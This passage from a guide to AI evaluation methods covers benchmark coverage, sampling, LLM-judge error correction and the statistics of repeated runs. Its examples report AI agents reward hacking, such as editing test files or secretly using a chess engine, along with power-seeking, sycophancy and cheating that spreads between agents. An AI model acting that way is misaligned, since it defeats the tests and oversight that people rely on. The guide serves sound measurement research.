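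The wording of the prompts caused much of the trouble. Most begin with "Can you" and give no details of the campaign, so a model can reasonably take them as questions about its abilities and truthfully answer "Yes, I can help with that" without producing any campaign material. Other prompts never mention politics. Meta's Llama 3 took one of these, a request for campaign materials suited to various demographic groups, to be about marketing and asked for more information.

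Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly sought a violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. A model that refused only this prompt and answered the other nine would still have a 90% failure rate in the category. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading. Other readers of the policy might classify some of the borderline prompts differently, but they would still have to explain why a borderline prompt belongs in a test of clear violations.

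Failure rates are hard to compare across categories. If one category has mild prompts and another has blatant ones, a difference in rates may reflect only how hard the prompts were. The comparison makes more sense when both sets of prompts come from real use, because each rate then measures how often that kind of failure occurs there.

### Counting coverage of the EU AI Act's categories

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked coverage on a much larger scale in *Bench-2-CoP*. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 benchmark questions into 22 of these categories. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's labels agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

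On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question can count towards several categories, so the shares overlap. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between them.

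The large question counts do not show that these behaviours are well tested. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied 88,648 of the hallucination questions, because any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human values test knowledge of ethical theories, which a model could have without acting on them.

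The zeros also have limits, because the questions came from only six benchmarks. Most of these test knowledge or reasoning, and nobody designed them to detect an agent that evades oversight. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although their own survey of developers' documents had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. This may help explain why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, nevertheless cites the study as finding zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". The study supports the narrower conclusion that a developer could not meet the code's demands with these six benchmarks.

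### Mapping the domain

A scorer can avoid many of these problems by drawing a domain map before writing any items. The map lists the forms of the behaviour, the people and situations that the claim covers, and the features that should vary from item to item.

In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) developed test prompts with an organisation of social workers in US schools. The social workers use chatbots to think through what they have seen in classrooms, such as a child who keeps biting other children. The researchers drafted a map of who writes the prompts, what makes a good reply, what every prompt must contain and what can vary. Six social workers revised the map until they all agreed on it. A language model then used it, along with some real examples, to write the test prompts.

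Six experts from the organisation compared these prompts with others that a model had written from examples and a two-sentence description. They consistently found the prompts based on the map more realistic. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the method works elsewhere, because the trial was small and took place within one organisation, whose staff had also helped draw up the map.

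A map also lets a scorer count the gaps in a test. Suppose a scorer is building a sycophancy test for a chatbot that helps university students, and the map has three forms of sycophancy and four subject areas, making 12 combinations. If the scorer wants at least ten items for each combination and nine combinations have that many, coverage is 75%. Truong and colleagues refine this count by giving partial credit to combinations with too few items. They also measure how varied and realistic the items are, because a test can have full coverage even if its items are near-copies of one implausible prompt.

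### Choosing a sample

The sampling plan sets how the scorer picks items from the domain, and the right plan depends on the claim. Attack prompts suit a claim about misuse, but *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* warns that a scorer who samples from deliberate attacks is likely to vastly overestimate how common a behaviour is in typical use.

For a claim about typical use, the scorer can sample a set number of items from each kind of request and weight the results by how common each kind is. If *W* is a kind's share of real requests and *p* is the rate of the behaviour on its items, the overall rate for *k* kinds is

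rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + … + *W*ₖ*p*ₖ

Suppose that 70% of the students' requests are for feedback on drafts, 25% are factual questions and 5% concern quarrels with classmates. The model is sycophantic on 4% of the feedback items, 10% of the factual items and 30% of the items about quarrels. If the test has equal numbers of each kind of item and no weights, the score is 14.7%. Weighting each kind by its share of requests lowers the score to 6.8%.

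The share of each kind of conversation in real use is hard to get for a system that nobody has used yet. Replaying conversations from an older chatbot does not fully solve the problem because, as Wallach and colleagues explain, what users write depends on what the previous system told them. Some researchers simulate users instead, but they need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

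### Reviewing the items

People who know the domain should read the items before any model is tested on them. A simple method is for at least two reviewers to independently write down which responses to each item would show the behaviour and which would not. If they disagree, or cannot think of a response that would clearly show it, the scorer rewrites or drops the item. This review would have caught at least the two political prompts that did not request a violation, and probably most of the borderline ones.

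Reviewers should also check the template, the fixed wording that a scorer wraps around many questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a serious flaw in SycEval's template. SycEval had reported that models give way more often to an objection made before they answer than to one made afterwards. But in the two mildest of its four levels of objection, only the early version named the user's preferred answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late version that also named an answer. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

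On the same 36 questions, moving the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question made one model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The placement of this instruction can therefore change which model looks better. Gupta and colleagues advise benchmark authors to check whether their objections name an answer and where they put the formatting instruction.

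A trial run with a deliberately useless model can expose other faults. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

### Adding control items

Control items look like the test items, but a response that would be sycophantic on a test item is appropriate on a control item. They serve the same purpose as the safe prompts in XSTest, which help detect a model that refuses everything.

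| Form of sycophancy | Test item | Control item |
|---|---|---|
| Retreating from an answer | The user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason | The user objects to a wrong answer and names the right one |
| Undeserved praise | A student asks for an opinion on a weak essay | A student asks for an opinion on an excellent essay |
| Taking the user's side | A user who behaved badly describes a quarrel | A user who behaved well describes a quarrel |

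Suppose two models both give up 30% of their correct answers under pressure. On the control items, where the user's corrections are valid, one model accepts 90% of them and the other accepts 30%. The first model often distinguishes good objections from bad ones, while the second changes its answer at the same rate whether or not the user is right. A test without controls would give both the same score, so Gupta and colleagues also want scorers to report harmful and helpful changes of answer separately.

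As a control, ELEPHANT describes the same quarrel twice in some of its items, once from each side, and marks a model as sycophantic if it clears both parties of blame. The scorer does not need to decide who was right, but must assume that at least one party was at fault, which may be wrong for a quarrel that began as a misunderstanding.

### Listing what is left out

No set of items covers everything, so the scorer should publish a list of what the test omits and why, as Artificial Analysis did for its Safety Index. The scorer can do this even if the items are secret. For the student test, the list might include languages other than English, questions about images, and long conversations in which a user keeps up the pressure. Long conversations matter because a model that keeps its position at first may still change it later. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026),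 SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

The name of the score should also reflect the list. "Sycophancy towards students in short English conversations" is clumsier than "sycophancy", but a buyer with French-speaking customers can see from it that the test did not cover them.

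## Checking the judge that turns responses into scores

A scorer with a clear definition and well-chosen items still has to decide whether each response shows the behaviour. A test of 20 models on 500 items produces 10,000 responses, more than most scorers can pay people to read. Automated evaluations therefore often use language models as graders, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). These models are cheap and fast, but their mistakes seldom cancel out when the scorer averages the labels.

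### How judge errors change a score

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of responses showing the behaviour that the judge marks as showing it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that the judge marks by mistake. If *a* is the true rate of the behaviour, the judge marks a share TPR of the *a* responses that show it and a share FPR of the 1 − *a* that do not. Therefore

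expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a single judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems in their example give harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
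|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Responses labelled correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and marks more of B's harmless ones as harmful. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines both kinds of mistake, so a scorer should report the true positive rate and false positive rate separately.

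Judges' error rates can differ between the models they score. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges also differ from one another. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from labelling a disproportionate share of the bad responses. Dropping those responses would make the tested models look better than they are.

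Whether judge errors raise or lower a score depends on the true rate of the behaviour. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel out, which in the notation used here is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The score is too high when the true rate is below this balance point and too low when it is above. The balance point is 40% for system A and 75% for system B, so a true rate of 50% gives a score that is too low for A and too high for B. Many behaviours that scorers care about are uncommon, so judge errors will often make them look more common than they are.

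### Correcting the score

If the scorer knows both error rates, solving the formula for *a* gives the true rate:

*a* = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

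The scorer has to estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled, and any mistake in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies errors. If the difference is 0.6, a 1-point error in the score becomes 1.7 points after correction, but if it is 0.1, the error becomes 10 points. With few labels, the corrected score can even be impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases.

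Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for others saves a lot of labelling, but it can make a comparison between models less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, so the "behaviour" being scored was answering correctly. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and the entire 95% confidence interval had Gemma behind.

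The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler used separate error rates for the two models, the estimate was close to a tie, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's labels differ between that sample and the full test. It put Gemma ahead by 15 points, about three times the true gap. No formula can make the comparison reliable when the judge is this inaccurate.

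The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the test as on the labelled sample. If the sample consists of short answers and the test of long conversations, the error rates measured on the sample may not apply. The formula also needs to be changed for a score that counts an item as failed if any of several attempts fails, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to fail a well-behaved model by mistake.

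### Why rare behaviours are hard to score

Suppose a model deceives the user in 1% of 10,000 responses, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The judge flags 90 of the 100 deceptive responses but also 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. The resulting score is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged responses are honest. The same judge would give a score of 2% to a model that never deceived anyone.

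A judge that caught every deception would make this score slightly less accurate by raising it to 3.0%, whereas halving the FPR would lower it to 1.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise concludes that false positives matter most for rare violations. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Its expert reviewers found that these false flags were usually on borderline material, so an inflated score may still reflect something users would dislike.

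The correction would recover the 1% only if the FPR were known very precisely. If the scorer had checked the judge on 200 honest responses and found 4 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR would be about 0.8% to 5%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%.

It is often better to have people read every flagged response. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) did this in *SysAdmin*, which tested seven models on 2,800 computer administration tasks. Their judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the task requires. People confirmed 40 of the 51, which lowers the overall rate from 1.8% to 1.4%.

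The results for the 2,749 unflagged tasks are less certain. Human reviewers read only some of them, found no missed cases, and assumed that the rest contained none. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no misses in *n* randomly chosen responses, the miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. If they had read 300 unflagged tasks, for example, up to 1% of the 2,749, or about 27, could still be misses, which would be enough to raise the overall rate to 2.4%.

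Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control in which they told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the judge recognises blatant cases, but weaker evidence that it recognises subtle ones, which a judge is most likely to miss.

In the deception example, people would read the 288 flagged responses and, say, 1,000 of the other 9,712. If they found no misses among the 1,000, the true rate in the whole set would probably lie between 0.9% and 1.2%. This takes fewer than 1,300 human labels and gives a much narrower range than the correction did.

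### An audit of four safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers tried to get four open-weight models that are now fairly old (two versions of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3) to comply with 100 harmful requests. People labelled only the responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers then ran four other judges on the labelled responses: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

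By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper prints the two percentages in swapped positions. So more than three-quarters of the screening judge's flags in this collection were false.

To test the other four judges, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to undisguised harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama to 58% for the larger Gemma.

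The screening removed nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals, and left responses that one judge had already misjudged or that were really harmful. Being right about half the time on these responses therefore doesn't mean that safety judges are right only half the time in general. For example, a judge that is right about all of 9,000 plain refusals and about half of 1,000 doubtful responses is about 95% accurate overall.

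The selection also rules out estimating the TPR or FPR for all responses, because nobody looked for harmful responses that the screening judge had missed or counted the harmless ones it had correctly passed. The 78% is therefore a share of flags, and using it as the FPR in the formula would be a serious mistake.

A failure rate counts only flagged responses, so a scorer who relied on the screening judge alone in the audited tests would have reported far too many failures. Running a second judge over the flags would not have helped much. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but disagreed with the human labels, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. When the researchers multiplied each test method's success rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed, the method that had looked most successful in one comparison came last.

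Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "harmful". The human labellers counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. A judge built to mark only useful instructions would disagree with them and still be correct by its own standard. Chouldechova and colleagues urge caution with published accuracy figures because few studies define success clearly enough for "accuracy" to have a definite meaning.

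Judges can do much better when the behaviour leaves clear traces. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the files that test their code. The researchers compared a language model judge with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. A judge's performance on one behaviour is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another.

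### Judges that favour their own responses

A judge may be too lenient when it grades responses from its own model. In a score for bad behaviour, this would lower the TPR for that model and make it look better compared with its rivals. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response avoids commas. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias changed scores by up to 10 points. A few judges, however, were harder on their own responses than on others'.

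Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that some of this apparent favouritism arises because a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may vote for its own wrong one. To control for this, they compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's equally wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. The bias is real in some cases, but studies without this control probably overstate it.

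Hiding the names of the models can remove some of a judge's preference for its own responses. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which give no clue to writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen each set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Real responses do have a style, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, each judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the difference.

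A scorer can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not being compared. This is difficult for a leaderboard that covers every major developer. The alternative is to use a panel of judges from several developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Severity, halo and new versions

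Researchers in educational testing have long studied similar problems in human examiners. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the field's methods to 12 language models that marked 977 Brazilian and 1,400 English-language school essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

The judges differed most in severity, or how harshly they marked. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the average marks of two trained people differed by about 1%.

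The usual check on a judge, correlating its marks with human marks, would not reveal this. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 judges' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation shows whether a judge puts essays in roughly the right order, and subtracting 100 points from every mark would not change the correlation. Similarly, two judges might agree about which responses are most flattering but use different thresholds for calling a response "sycophantic", and so produce very different rates of sycophancy.

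Halo is the tendency to let one impression influence several marks, as when an examiner who likes an essay's style also overrates its argument. Whether models show more halo than trained people remains an open question. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they do, but it used different essays and marking schemes for the two groups, and the result reversed when Sunkavalli put both on the same essays and scheme. Asking the models for each mark in a separate request roughly halved their halo. A scorer whose judge rates flattery, dishonesty and harm together could try this, since halo would make these behaviours look more closely related than they are.

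In all five cases Sunkavalli examined, a new version of the judge gave different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored responses 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor, and the smallest change was 19 points. A leaderboard that switched judges mid-year could show a trend even if no tested model had changed. The usual agreement statistics also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected them to miss such shifts.

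Sunkavalli also tested remedies. Comparing a judge with human marks on 100 essays and subtracting the average difference cut its typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no fixed adjustment can remove. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all essays wrongly. After the adjustment it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Marking the same essay repeatedly made the average steadier but no more accurate. (Variation between judges and between runs is part of a score's total error, which the next section covers.)

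These figures come from essay marking, and the same judges may not be equally harsh when scoring sycophancy. The human marks for the Brazilian essays are also an imperfect standard, because they came from online correction services and the dataset does not identify the markers.

### When people disagree

All of these checks use human labels as the reference, but people also disagree with each other. On the English essays, two trained people's marks correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set. The best judges' marks correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with those of one of these people, so part of the judges' apparent error may be human inconsistency.

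Labellers can also disagree because of their backgrounds. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled posts very differently from people without that knowledge, and another which found that labellers' demographics influenced what they called hate speech. A scorer who measures offensive content should therefore say whose judgement the labels represent. Averaging labels from two groups with different standards may produce a reference that neither group would accept.

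Human labelling errors distort a judge's measured accuracy most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a perfect judge marks exactly the 100 deceptive responses among 10,000. People label those 100 correctly but also mislabel 2% of the 9,900 honest responses as deceptive, for a total of 298 "deceptive" labels. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge would seem to have a TPR of only 34%. Lee and colleagues' method, like most corrections, assumes that the labellers have already settled their disagreements and that the resulting labels are correct.

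### A validation procedure

A scorer can check a judge in six steps.

1. **Write the rubric.** The rubric should define the behaviour, give examples on both sides of the line, and explain what to do with empty or garbled responses. People and the judge should follow the same rubric. If two careful people cannot apply it consistently, the scorer should revise it before testing any judge.

2. **Draw a fresh sample.** The sample should include responses from every model in the comparison, and responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Scorers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with people on some practice cases, as Azarm and colleagues did when their judge proved too strict. Those cases will make the judge look better than it is, so the scorer needs new ones to measure its error rates.

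3. **Label blind.** At least two people should label each response independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which tends to pull people towards it. The scorer should decide in advance how to settle disagreements, perhaps with a third labeller, and should report how often they occurred.

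4. **Collect enough labels.** Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate. With *s* for the raw score, *n* for the number of test responses, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of labelled responses with and without the behaviour, it is

 variance = [*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

 The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table after this list gives three examples.

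5. **Report error rates for each model.** The scorer should give the TPR and FPR for each model with confidence intervals, along with the number of responses the judge refused to label. Fiedler recommends comparing TPR − FPR between models before sharing any correction. Even similar values are no guarantee. On mathematics questions, where the same two models were almost tied, the intervals did not rule out equal values, yet the shared correction still put one model 6 to 9 points behind. A scorer should not rank two models whose scores are this close on the strength of a shared correction.

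6. **Repeat the check when the judge changes.** The scorer should use a fixed version of the judge where the provider offers one, and keep a set of labelled responses to run again after any update to the model or its instructions. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest needed about 100. Rare behaviours will need many more, because 20 responses would seldom reveal a change in FPR from 1% to 2%. If the judge has changed, the scorer should run the new version on the saved responses of every model before comparing old scores with new ones.

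| Example | Test responses | Labelled with the behaviour | Labelled without it | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate 30%, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | ±5.4 points |
| True rate 1%, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.02 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | ±2.2 points |
| True rate 1%, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.02 | 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 | ±0.8 points |

A few hundred labels per model are enough to roughly estimate the rate of a common behaviour. For a rare behaviour, even 2,000 labelled responses without it leave a margin of error almost as large as the rate itself, so the scorer should have people read every flagged response and a large random sample of the rest.

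## Measuring how repeatable the score is

Even with a perfect judge, repeating the whole test would give a slightly different score. The size of the difference depends on what changes between the two tests. Rerunning the same items an hour later might move a cheating score by half a point, while writing new items could move it by several points. Readers therefore need to know which of these changes a published margin of error allows for.

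### What can change between two tests

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may cheat in one run of a task and work honestly in the next. The choice of items often matters more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark, MirrorCode. None of the 20 models that Gray Swan has tested on its own tasks cheats that often. ("Reward hacking" is the field's term for cheating that satisfies a task's checks without doing what the task intends.)

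Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of 5 runs. An agent trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the first prompt may have measured a misunderstanding as well as dishonesty.

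The test software adds its own variation. Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which swapping one simulated customer for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Changing the judge can also change the score, as the previous section showed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known shortcuts in each task, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. However, the program can find only the planted shortcuts.

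Finally, a company can update a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli checked for this by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. A scorer can likewise repeat a few fixed items on the model being tested. If the answers change noticeably, the scorer may be averaging results from two different models.

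### Why 1,000 runs can be worth only 150

Gray Swan reports cheating scores of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, each averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each agent attempts every variant of a scenario five times, but does not say how many variants each scenario has. If each had only one, there would be 125 runs per agent and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have more than one variant.

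Suppose that there were 1,000 runs, 40 for each scenario. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it would settle at over endless repetitions. For *n* independent runs and a cheating rate *p*, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a rate of 4.1%, this gives a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9% to 5.3%. But the 40 runs in a scenario share the same task, temptation and much of the same wording. If something about one scenario makes Claude more likely to take the shortcut, Claude will cheat in many of the 40 runs. The extra runs give a more precise cheating rate for that scenario, but they don't show how Claude would act in a different one.

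To allow for this, the scorer can calculate a cheating rate for each scenario and treat the 25 rates as the data. If those rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of their average is 8 / √25 = 1.6 points. About 150 independent runs would give the same precision, so most of the 1,000 runs add very little precision.

The 8 points are an assumption, but they give a result close to the only interval that Faisal quotes. That interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, and it implies a standard error of about 1.7 points.

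The right standard error depends on the claim. The smaller figure, 0.6, is about right for a claim that covers only these 25, because a repeat of the test would use the same scenarios. A buyer who wants to know how the agent behaves on other tasks needs the larger figure.

Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from cheating in every scenario or in just two. If the cheating is spread evenly, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.9 points. If it all occurs in two scenarios, the standard error for new scenarios is 5.5 points, and the score is a poor predictor of how Gemini would do on another 25 scenarios.

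Scenarios that share an environment may also resemble one another, and if they do, the scorer should group the runs by environment. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reports cheating rates over eight environments with Wilson intervals, whose standard formula assumes independent runs. Intervals calculated that way can be much too narrow for a claim about new environments.

When agents can see each other's work, their scores may not be independent, so a scorer who tests agents in teams or networks should count each team or network as one observation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

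### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Gemini 4 Neon scores 3.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose their scenario rates have standard deviations of 12 and 8 points, which gives standard errors of 2.4 and 1.6. If Gray Swan had tested them on separate sets of scenarios, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.4² + 1.6²) = 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −1.8 to 9.6 points, so Claude could still cheat more than Gemini.

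But both models faced the same scenarios, and a scenario that tempts one model probably tempts the other. A paired comparison subtracts one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and finds the standard error of those 25 differences. This removes the variation that the two models share. If *r* is the correlation between their scenario rates, then

standard error of the gap = √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2*r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂)

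With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the interval becomes 0.5 to 7.3, so the same data now support the conclusion that Gemini cheats more on tasks of this kind. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal, and a scorer who publishes only separate intervals leaves out some of the evidence.

Readers can do this calculation themselves if the scorer releases results by scenario. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes free data for each model and environment, which would allow a paired comparison with 11 differences.

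The number of runs still matters for a single model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks, using three prompts that differed in how firmly they forbade cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the mildest prompt to 8.5% with the strictest. That fall is too large to be chance, but Kouremetis also reports that the prompt made four models cheat more. The 1,518 runs work out at one per model, task and prompt, so each of those four models had 23 runs per prompt. A rise from two cheating runs to four would be an increase of 9 percentage points, but could easily be luck.

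### What zero failures can show

The formula for independent runs breaks down when a model never fails, because it gives a standard error of zero. The scorer should report an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so higher rates are unlikely. (The previous section used the same rule for a judge's missed cases.)

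*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 95% confidence, zero cheating in 100 independent runs would rule out rates above about 3%, and zero in 1,000 would rule out rates above about 0.3%. Repeated runs of the same scenarios provide less evidence about new ones. If an agent never cheated in 40 runs of each of 25 scenarios, the limit would be about 0.3% for those scenarios but could be as high as about 11% for new ones. This is because an agent that always cheats in 11% of scenarios has about a 5% chance of meeting none of them in a sample of 25.

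For very small samples, the scorer should solve the equation exactly. Hoang's 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and the 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. These ranges are still far apart, so 25 runs were enough to show that the definition made a difference on that one task.

### Generalisability theory

Classical test theory puts every source of random variation into a single error term. Generalisability theory, an extension of it, estimates each source separately and then predicts how reliable a different test design would be.

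The scorer first runs a study in which several models attempt every item more than once and every judge labels the responses. The scorer then uses analysis of variance, a statistical method, to split the differences in scores into parts. Suppose the results, in squared percentage points, are as follows.

- Models differ in their average cheating rate, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points).
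- Some items tempt particular models more than others. This model-by-item variance is 100.
- Judges are harsher on some models than on others. This model-by-judge variance is 4.
- The remaining variation, mostly from run to run, has a variance of 400. This is about what one would expect from single runs of an agent that cheats 4% of the time.

Averaging reduces each part by the number of times the test samples it. With *I* items, *J* judges and *K* runs per item for each judge,

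reliability = 25 / (25 + 100/*I* + 4/*J* + 400/(*I* × *J* × *K*))

| Design | Items | Judges | Runs | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 1 | 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 0.68 |
| Twice the runs | 25 | 1 | 8 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 0.71 |
| Twice the items | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 0.76 |
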